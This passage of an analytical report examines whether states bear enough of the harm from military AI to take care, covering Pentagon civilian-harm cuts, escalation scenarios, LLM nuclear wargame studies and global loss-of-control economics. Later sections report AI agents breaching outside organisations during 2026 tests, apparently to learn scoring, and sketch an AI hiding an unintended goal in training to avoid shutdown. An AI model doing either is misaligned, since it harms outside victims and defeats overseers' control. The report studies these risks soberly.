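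In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed shrinking or eliminating the centre. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the instruction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but most of the programme had stopped long before then. The Army ended funding for the database and for red-team instructors. Specialists left or moved to other jobs, and the steering committee stopped meeting. An official at one command said the command had given up most of its specialists and their duties by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. None of the 11 objectives was fully met by the deadline.

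The policy lost most of its effect while it was still formally in force. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have the policy, but that offered limited protection. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, told the inspectors that the Pentagon was complying because it had named a senior official for civilian harm and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspectors replied that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy and that the centre has specific tasks to perform. They concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy. Victims cannot sue to enforce these requirements, so enforcement depends on Congress.

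### Staff and money

Nobody has published one authoritative count of the staff. The figures below come from ProPublica, Fadel and Bowman, Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* (2026), and The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Just Security author works for the advocacy group CIVIC, and The Intercept's article draws on the centre's unreleased annual report.

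| Part of the programme | Source | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | ProPublica | Just under 200 | About 24, some part-time |
| Everyone | Fadel and Bowman | Over 150 | About 24 |
| Everyone | Just Security | Over 160 | About a tenth |
| The centre | The Intercept | 40 | 9 |
| The centre | Just Security | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Central Command | ProPublica | 16 | 1 |
| Central Command | Just Security | About 10 | 1 |

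Some of these differences probably come from which staff were counted. The centre's nine remaining staff were seven civilians and two members of the military, so the count of seven probably leaves out the military. Its original 40 included contractors. Other differences probably depend on whether a source counted authorised posts or the people in them, and whether it included officers who did this work alongside another job. The Joint Staff told the inspectors that it had only two dedicated posts and that its other people treated the work as a side duty. By every count, the programme lost more than four fifths of its staff.

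ProPublica reports that the centre cost about $7 million a year and the whole programme about $80 million. According to Just Security, the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that it would need a similar amount, $72.8 million. Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, labelled "conflict operations analysis", but it is unclear whether the Pentagon spent it on protecting civilians. The Pentagon appears to have requested nothing for 2027.

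If each life is valued at $10 million, a programme costing $80 million a year would have to prevent eight deaths a year to justify its cost, counting everyone's losses. A state that bore only 6 per cent of the loss would need it to prevent about 133. But the programme could also cover its cost by preventing wasted missiles. Tomahawks cost about $2 million each, so its staff would save $80 million a year by stopping 40 of them from hitting the wrong buildings.

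### What the commanders said

Early in 2025 Hegseth polled the heads of the military's 11 combatant commands about the programme. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) describes the three options he offered:

- cut 65 per cent of the staff but keep the programme running
- keep only a small central office in Washington
- eliminate the programme.

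Nine commanders chose the first option. The heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three and asked to keep the programme intact.

None of the options left the programme alone, so the nine votes for a 65 per cent cut do not show whether those commanders wanted a cut or would have kept every post. But Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, separately asked to keep all 16 of its staff and said it needed at least nine to function. The two outright refusals are less informative than they seem, because those commands carry out few conventional air strikes.

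Central Command's reasons matter most because it expected to do much of the bombing. It warned Hegseth that cuts would make American operations less efficient through "an increased risk of target misidentification" and a poorer understanding of the battlefield. In another memo, it said the work had made its forces more precise and therefore more lethal. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands gave the inspectors similar warnings. A strike on the wrong target wastes munitions and takes staff away from their normal work to deal with the consequences. It can also damage alliances and prolong a war.

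These are harms to the United States. The people responsible for missions claimed that protecting foreign civilians also protected their own operations, the same argument Michael Horowitz makes about weapons that work.

They may have chosen the argument to suit their audience. Hegseth had made "lethality" his priority, and Bryant had suggested renaming the centre the "Center for Precision Warfare" to make it more acceptable to him. Managers also tend to resist losing staff. But commanders made the same case elsewhere. In June 2025, after the cuts had begun, Admiral Brad Cooper told senators that civilian harm puts troops at risk, according to a letter from ten Democratic lawmakers to Hegseth, published by Rep. Crow's office (2026). The warning about misidentification could also be checked by comparing targeting errors before and after the cuts.

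The civilian-led Army department agreed with eliminating the programme, calling the work redundant. It also had a financial reason to object to the programme, because it hosted the centre and paid for the database but did not gain most from them. Much of the benefit went to commands that it does not run.

### The case for cutting it

Hegseth served as an infantry officer in Iraq and Afghanistan, and his main complaint is that lawyers and officials restrict soldiers too much. He told generals and admirals there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". He is partly concerned about American lives, since a soldier who has to wait for permission may be shot first. In the care model, he is claiming that delay, d, does a lot of harm.

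Critics of the Pentagon's programme to prevent civilian harm argue that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that another layer of oversight could make commanders hesitate when they need to act quickly. The concern about hesitation applies only partly to this programme. Ismay and Khan point out in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that the senior commander in a war zone signs the rules of engagement. The programme's specialists advised on targets and had no power to stop a strike, although advice can also slow decisions.

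The programme's supporters had also made it hard to defend. In 2024 GAO found that some officials did not know what would count as improvement, and it recommended setting goals and measures to show whether the plan was working. The Pentagon, then under Austin, did not agree to do so, so nobody had numbers to give when new leadership asked what the programme was achieving for $80 million a year.

Hegseth had no numbers either. Horton, Kelly and Lamothe (2025), in *Pentagon moves to gut operations focused on reducing civilian harm*, report that officials were ordered on the new administration's first day to plan the centre's closure, which left no time to evaluate the centre. Hegseth may have given more weight than his commanders did to the drawbacks of delay, or less to civilian lives. He would also feel few of the consequences that worry a commander, such as a failed strike or an ally withdrawing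 permission to use a base.

After the school strike in Minab brought pressure from Congress, Colby sent Hegseth a new proposal in April 2026. It would restore the programme with 70 full-time staff, let every regional command rebuild a team, and move the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff. Colby wrote that this would keep 35 per cent of the programme, which was the largest option Hegseth had offered nine commanders in early 2025 and the one they chose.

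Fadel and Bowman reported on 31 August that Hegseth had not signed it, and no decision seems to have become public since. Congress could force a decision through the 2027 budget. But Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that defence funding was still unsettled in mid-November and that Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

### Did the programme save lives?

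Nobody has shown that the civilian harm programme made armed forces take more care. Some former officials told ProPublica in March 2026 that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. In July, current and former staff told ProPublica that it was impossible to know whether a fuller team would have prevented deaths in Yemen and Iran. The second view is easier to defend because the programme was close to full strength for only a few months, and the same government that cut it also relaxed the rules for using force and ordered many more strikes.

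The programme's former staff say they would have begun mapping civilian sites in Iran months before the war. That might have revealed that the record of the Minab school was out of date, though the error had also gone uncorrected while the programme was fully staffed.

The damage to investigations is clearer. Admiral Cooper, by then head of Central Command, told senators in May 2026 that the command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals. Five days later he told a House committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing them, and that only Minab matched an American strike. Just Security considers such a quick review inconsistent with the Pentagon's own procedures. By then American forces had fired 13,629 munitions in the war, and the command had one active investigation into civilian casualties, which left it little chance to find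 mistakes and learn from them.

The remaining staff have turned to AI. The Intercept reports that the centre used Maven to develop a tool that gives commanders more information about civilians in an area. It also built a prototype assistant that cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. This could greatly reduce the effort that care takes, which is the second effect in the care model. But the published figure doesn't measure accuracy. An assistant working from old records could quickly produce a wrong assessment, and few specialists remain to check it.

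### Counting casualties in Afghanistan

In 2008 NATO's force in Afghanistan set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell, a small office that logged reports of civilians killed or hurt by international troops. Commanders could then see which situations repeatedly led to civilian harm, such as soldiers firing on cars that approached a checkpoint. NATO later enlarged the cell into a team that also worked on prevention. The force's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, believed that every innocent person killed created at least ten new enemies, and in July 2009 he restricted air strikes on houses.

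The UN mission in Afghanistan counted civilian deaths separately. Its annual reports at the time gave these figures for deaths caused by international and Afghan government forces:

| Year | All civilian deaths caused by these forces | Deaths from their air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 |
| 2011 | 410 | 187 |
| 2012 | 316 | 126 |

Between 2008 and 2010, deaths fell by 47 per cent and deaths from air strikes by 69 per cent, while the number of foreign troops roughly doubled. These figures are much better evidence than anything from the American programme, but they don't show how much of the fall was due to counting and how much to McChrystal's order, which relied partly on the counts. The extra troops may also have reduced the need to call in aircraft.

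Many soldiers complained that the restrictions put them in danger. Deaths among foreign troops rose from about 300 in 2008 to about 700 in 2010, though the force had also grown and was fighting in more dangerous areas. Larry Lewis, who analysed the campaign for the US military, argued in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) that protecting civilians had not visibly raised the force's own casualties or made it less effective. If he was right, McChrystal's order did his troops little harm, but no one can test how many would have died without it.

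After the United States loosened its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017, civilian deaths rose again. Neta Crawford found in *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes* (2020) that international air strikes killed about 330 per cent more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. Over the same period, the number of weapons released by American aircraft rose from about 1,300 a year to about 7,400, so deaths per weapon fell. The looser rules seem to have led to more deaths mainly by allowing more strikes.

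NATO also had unusually strong reasons of its own to protect Afghans, because its soldiers lived among them. In Libya in 2011, where it fought only from the air, it had no comparable tracking office. It said it had confirmed no civilian deaths, while Human Rights Watch documented 72 in *Unacknowledged Deaths* (2012). That is a low toll for seven months of bombing, so NATO evidently chose its targets with care even though Libyans could not retaliate. It was acting under a UN mandate to protect civilians, which made every death embarrassing and may also explain why it made so little effort to find out whom it had killed.

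## Who bears the cost of a war that AI escalates by mistake?

Unlike most civilians who lose relatives in a mistaken air strike, a rival state has an army that can hit back. Inadvertent escalation is therefore likely to hurt the state whose system made the error. The amount of harm depends on how the error leads to fighting and how far the fighting spreads.

### How an error could widen a conflict

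A false warning could lead to such a war. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile flames. An AI system that compared several sensors might catch such an error, or might present it more convincingly to an officer with less time to question it. If the Soviet Union had fired, Americans would have died first, then Soviet citizens when the United States retaliated, and later people in countries that had taken no part. The Soviet Union, whose system was faulty, would have lost roughly as much as the United States.

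An autonomous weapon could also start a fight its government did not want. Suppose an uncrewed boat in disputed waters mistakes a signal flare from a rival's coastguard ship for a missile launch and sinks the ship, killing 20 sailors. The state that deployed the boat loses nobody unless the rival retaliates. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival kills 20 people in return and the matter ends there, the expected toll is 30 deaths, a third of them on the deploying state's side. If the rival were too weak to respond, the deploying state's share would be close to zero.

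A rival's response to a mistaken attack is hard to predict, partly because the rival may not believe it was a mistake. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, some Iranian leaders apparently took the attack as a deliberate sign that the United States would go further. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. The error may therefore have helped to end the war, though another government might have retaliated.

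Two automated systems could also react to each other faster than people can intervene. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a defensive AI that responds automatically to suspicious activity on its network. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before officials work out what happened. The first people hurt might be patients in a hospital whose computers stop working, with soldiers in danger only later. Either government could prevent this by making its system wait for a person's approval, but the delay would be harmful if the attack were real.

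AI systems built for civilian use have already acted across borders without being told to. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack, but China might have interpreted the same intrusion differently, especially during a crisis. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, American and Chinese experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

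### Who would starve after a nuclear war

In a small clash, nearly all the victims belong to the two sides. A nuclear war could also harm people in other countries, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022, Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after such a war. They ran a climate model with different amounts of soot and used the results to predict harvests and fish catches. They assumed that countries had eaten their stored food, that international trade in food had stopped, and that people were eating half the grain normally fed to livestock.

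| War | Nuclear weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year | Of these, outside the two main warring states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million | Not calculated |
| India–Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | At least 1.1 billion |
| United States–Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | At least 4.9 billion |

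The last column is a simple lower limit, found by subtracting the 2010 populations of the two main warring states from the total, as if everybody in them starved. The American–Russian case also includes attacks on China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. Even if everybody in all seven countries starved, they would make up about 40 per cent of the total.

In the largest India–Pakistan war scenario, bystanders could lose a larger share of their food than the countries that fought, because cooling does more damage to farming at higher latitudes. The food available in the second year falls by 18 per cent in India and 16 per cent in Pakistan, but by 79 per cent in the United States, 82 per cent in China and 89 per cent in Russia. These figures leave out bombed roads and radioactive contamination, which would make hunger in India and Pakistan worse.

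If a war with Russia killed the whole US population, more than 300 million people, that would be about 6 per cent of the 5.3 billion. Though the share is low, the prospect of losing that many of its own people gives a government strong reason to prevent a nuclear war.

The estimates depend heavily on how people behave. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* reports Xia's own caution that the study makes many simplifying assumptions about the food system. If countries shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the grain normally fed to livestock, everybody would have enough even after the largest India–Pakistan war. Neutral governments could therefore prevent many of these deaths by continuing to trade, but frightened governments might well ban exports.

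Critics also dispute the climate assumptions. Xia's team set the amount of soot reaching the upper atmosphere as an input instead of having the model calculate it. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. They thought significant global cooling was highly unlikely. Scientists who disagreed replied that Reisner's team had modelled an American suburb, which has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city.

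Large forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 give some support to the idea that soot can rise. Their smoke reached the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it higher, and it lasted for months. But even the smallest war in the table involves at least 250 times as much soot as those fires put into the stratosphere.

If Reisner is right, most victims of an India–Pakistan war would be Indian or Pakistani, and each government would bear a large share of the harm. If Xia is right, most victims of the largest war could live in countries with no say in it.

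### Why a state might accept too much risk

A government may ignore its rival's losses or even welcome them. Suppose 40 per cent of a war's harm would fall on the state that fields the AI, 40 per cent on its rival and 20 per cent on neutral countries. If the state cares only about its own losses, its β is 0.4, and in the earlier worked example it spends about $46 million on safety instead of $64 million. If it counts a quarter of the rival's loss as a gain, β falls to 0.3 and it spends $40 million. If it counts all of the rival's loss as a gain, that gain cancels its own loss and it spends nothing.

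Neutral countries have even less influence than the rival because they usually cannot threaten to retaliate. They cannot make two nuclear powers test their warning systems, and after a nuclear war there might be no government left with the money to compensate them.

A state might also want some risk because it helps in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling described this tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two nuclear powers dispute an island worth 5 units to each, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. Neither can credibly threaten to start that war on purpose, but one of them can send patrols that create a 1 per cent chance of an accidental war. The rival now faces an expected loss of 10 for holding on to something worth 5, so it has a reason to give way. The state sending the patrols faces the same expected loss if the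 rival stands firm, so it gains from sending them only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the rival will back down immediately.

This works only if the rival notices the danger and can end it by conceding. A hidden software fault meets neither condition. If a fault in the patrol boats creates a 1 per cent chance of war but the rival thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent, the rival calculates an expected loss of only 1 and keeps the island. Both sides then run the full risk and neither gains from it. A fault in an early-warning system is worse, because it still threatens both countries after the rival has conceded.

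The state would do better with boats that are safe but look dangerous. If the real chance of war were 0.01 per cent but the rival believed it was 1 per cent, the state would get the same bargaining advantage as from a real 1 per cent chance, at a hundredth of the risk. Schelling's argument therefore doesn't justify skipping tests, though it may give the state a reason to keep good results secret.

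The argument does apply to risks that a government creates in public. A state can announce that its boats will fire without human approval, and recall them if the rival gives way, even if it does not know their exact error rate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that experiments by Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. A government that believed this might give a machine more authority than it otherwise would.

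States also automate for reasons other than frightening others. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. It kept the system secret, so Perimeter could not have worked as a threat. Some of the people involved said it was meant to let leaders wait out an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the attack proved real. If so, automation may have made a war by mistake less likely.

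### Language models in simulated crises

Language models already help American officers draft courses of action in Maven, so the models' advice could escalate a crisis even if people make every decision. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which models governed eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The team ran each of five models through three scenarios, ten times per scenario, with one model playing all eight countries in each run.

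GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat took nuclear action in every scenario, though such actions were only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their total. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions. No model became significantly more peaceful over the 14 days, and in some runs escalation rose by more than half in one turn. These models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept.

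Payne, who works at King's College London, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. In each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

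The game also simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with something more drastic. The simulation disclosed the accident only to that model. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a larger nuclear campaign in the other, both already near the top of the scale. Gemini chose all-out war once.

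Some models tried to exploit their accidents on the grounds that the opponent might now think them reckless, an argument similar to Schelling's. But opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes, and after only 18 per cent of those that reached tactical nuclear use or beyond.

The rules explain part of this aggression. In each turn the side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won regardless of how many of its people survived. In effect, the models were playing governments that suffered little of the harm of a nuclear war, so the results are a poor guide to what they would advise if told to protect the population. GPT-5.2 also escalated more under deadlines, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The size of that effect is uncertain because there were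 only 21 games and the two conditions used different scenarios.

Models seem to opt for nuclear use much less often when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and every model chose actual use in less than 2 per cent.

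Models had more chances to use nuclear weapons in Payne's games, but this probably accounts for only part of the difference. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 27 per cent of games. The three models did so in between 64 and 86 per cent of games. The reward for escalating probably explains much of the rest.

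Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the advice might change. On average, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of the difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

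The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and it does not let models negotiate or ask for more information. In an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. None of these experiments shows what happens when a model advises officials who can question it.

A state that would have to fight the resulting war has good reason to test such advice before relying on it, and asking a model the same question several times takes little effort. The Pentagon has shown some interest in such tests. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that it was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict.

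### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, jointly endorsed the principle.

These promises are consistent with the idea that states take care when they would bear much of the loss. But they are easy to make, since few leaders would want to hand such a decision to a machine anyway. They also leave much of the danger in place. A leader could keep the final decision and still rely on a false warning from an AI system, much as the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 relied on its computer. And a promise about nuclear weapons would not stop an uncrewed boat or an automated cyberattack from starting the conflict.

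In 2026 the United States and China began to discuss a wider range of risks. In their accounts of their September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, while China said that AI must stay under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no way to enforce or verify them. It compares them with the voluntary measures that the United States and the Soviet Union used to reduce misunderstandings during the Cold War.

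Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. The two governments would also have to settle which decisions the understanding covers and how involved a person must be. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

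Experts have proposed more specific rules. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. BOL News reports that neither government has formally adopted the proposals and that some experts doubt the existing military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that for the incident channel, each country would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents.

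A working hotline would serve both countries' own interests, since each could explain its own accidents and check whether the other's were deliberate. The talks are therefore some evidence that both governments recognise how much a mistaken war would harm them. The evidence is weak, because neither has yet sacrificed much or accepted much delay, and both worry about restrictions that might slow their technology. Countries whose people might starve after someone else's nuclear war are not part of the talks.

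Governments have sometimes done more to prevent this kind of accident. After the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963. That decade, the United States also began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe to prevent unauthorised use. The locks cost money and might have delayed a launch in wartime. A similar step for AI would be a mandatory pause before an automated system could respond to an apparent attack, even at the risk of losing the first exchange.

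## How much of a global loss of control would the responsible state bear?

Suppose an army launches 200 attack drones after promising to keep them under human control, and enemy jamming then blocks the order to recall them. The drones go on choosing targets until their batteries run out an hour later. They may kill many people, but their battery life and range keep the incident contained. The state that fielded them bears a large share of the harm if they are over its own trenches and a small share if they are over a foreign town.

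A worldwide catastrophe would require a far more capable system that could keep itself running and act in many places at once. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley sketch how this might happen. Developers train AI by rewarding certain outputs, and a system may learn a goal they did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. That was harmless, but a powerful system with an unintended goal might work out that a shutdown would stop it from reaching that goal. It could then behave well in training and hide the goal until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response.

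Military use might make a loss of control more likely. Armed forces want systems that keep working when an enemy tries to jam them or shut them down, and the same resilience would hinder operators trying to regain control. But armed forces dislike losing control of powerful weapons, as Michael Horowitz points out. The system might also come from a civilian company, whose government would then be responsible mainly for having allowed it.

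### The incidents of 2026

AI agents from American developers broke into outside organisations several times in 2026. None of the incidents was military, and all were contained. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

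The direct victims were all outsiders, but the developers suffered consequences too. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic stopped some tests and training for several weeks. Axios reported in September that a US senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI.

An armed force might face milder consequences, because a foreign victim of a classified military system might never learn who was responsible. Hugging Face, by contrast, could investigate the attack, and it announced the breach four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely cause. The incidents are also weak evidence of how a state would respond to the risk of a global catastrophe, because the state would itself be a victim.

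### A small share of an enormous loss

The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent. If a catastrophe killed people everywhere at the same rate, they would bear those shares of the deaths, whichever of the two had caused it. The American share is as low as in some of the earlier examples of harm to foreign civilians, but if everyone died, each country would still lose everything it has.

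In the care formula from earlier in the report, safety spending rises with the logarithm of the harm that a state counts. Cutting the state's share of the harm from 1 to 0.04 therefore reduces its safety spending by the same amount, however large the harm is. That amount may be the state's whole safety budget if the harm is small, but only part of it if the harm is vast.

In an invented example, a catastrophe would kill 5 billion people, and each life is valued at $10 million. Without safety work, it has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and each $10 billion spent on safety removes about a tenth of the remaining risk.

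| Who decides | Borne share | Safety spending | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body that counts everyone equally | 1 | $852 billion | 1 in 500,000 |
| China | 0.17 | $675 billion | 1 in 85,000 |
| United States | 0.04 | $530 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Britain | 0.008 | $369 billion | 1 in 4,000 |

The United States spends 38 per cent less than would be best for everyone. It spent nothing in the earlier example of a faulty targeting system, where its share was also 4 per cent, because its own expected loss was $20 million, compared with $20 trillion here.

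The size of the cut in spending depends on the curve. On the flatter curve used earlier as a check, the United States would spend $1.3 trillion instead of the ideal $7 trillion, about four fifths less. The remaining risk would be 25 times the ideal level on the first curve and five times on the second. But even on the flatter curve, a purely selfish United States would remove 93 per cent of the original risk. Bearing a small share of the loss can explain why a government does too little about a danger this large, but not why a government that believed in the danger would do almost nothing.

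### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion using the kind of test that American agencies apply to road safety. They consider the combined risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put this risk at about 1.85 per cent over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

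They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, including vaccine research, taking nuclear missiles off high alert and work on AI safety. Their argument that it would pay for itself goes as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
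3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The calculation gives foreign lives no value. About 80 per cent of the benefit, measured in years of life, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the result does not depend on concern for future generations either.

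The share of the loss that a state bears still matters for more expensive measures. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by the same amount would not be worth its cost to the United States alone, but Shulman and Thornley note that a coalition of countries could share the cost and all gain. If every life in the world were valued at $7 million, the same reduction would be worth about $18 trillion. A United States that counted only its own losses would therefore wrongly reject measures costing between $646 billion and $18 trillion, but it would have no selfish reason to reject cheaper ones.

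The first step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand imagined worlds like ours. They call this a low bar and think the true effect is about five times as large. A sceptic can disagree, and the estimate can't be checked against past cases because no such catastrophe has happened.

The package is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, so the argument does not show that spending hundreds of billions on them would be worthwhile. However, on the same figures, $10 billion for AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 65,000. A reduction that small is much easier to believe. Shulman and Thornley put actual spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year.

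### Disbelief and short horizons

Officials may doubt that the danger is real. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. But they admit that answers to an earlier survey changed implausibly with small differences in wording, and that the risk from AI is the most speculative of the three they consider. An official who ignores such numbers may therefore be acting reasonably.

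Bearing only a small share of the loss does the most harm to a state's spending decisions when its officials think the danger is remote. In the example above, the United States stops spending if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 20,000, whereas a body that counted everyone's losses would stop only below 1 in 500,000. If both put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the United States spends nothing and the other body spends about $161 billion.

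One government that doubts the danger may be enough to cause the harm, even if the average opinion among governments is sensible. Shulman and Thornley describe a winner's curse, in which the country or company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to deploy a risky system.

Short horizons might matter even more than disbelief. Ordinary discounting at 7 per cent a year makes a loss 30 years away count for about an eighth as much as one today, and in the example this would lower American spending from $530 billion to $327 billion. But a minister who cares only about the next election and expects no catastrophe before it has no reason to spend anything.

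That minister could die in the catastrophe too, unlike a programme manager whose faulty software kills soldiers. This personal risk is a weaker incentive than it sounds, because anyone who campaigns for more prevention does much of the work and receives a tiny part of the benefit, and voters who have never heard of the danger are unlikely to reward the effort.

### Fear of a rival's victory

A government might believe in the danger and still run the risk because it fears losing to a rival more. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the United States and China are likely to compete more intensely to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the care model, delay adds to the cost of safety work, but in the example above, the United States would abandon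 that work only if every dollar spent on it caused $199 worth of delay. A government would put the cost of delay that high only if it saw a rival's victory as a disaster in itself.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team's score is its capability minus the safety level it chooses, and the highest score wins. A winner that chose safety level s succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

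If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ = 1, two teams at full enmity run a 50 per cent risk of disaster. Halving their enmity removes the risk completely. With five teams, the same change only lowers it from 80 to 60 per cent. All the teams know that they would lose everything in a disaster, so bearing one's own loss in full is not enough to produce safe behaviour.

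Knowing more about the rival can increase the risk, which rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two hostile teams can see each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same problem for states introducing a dangerous military technology. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, public knowledge is safer than each state knowing only its own capability, except when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

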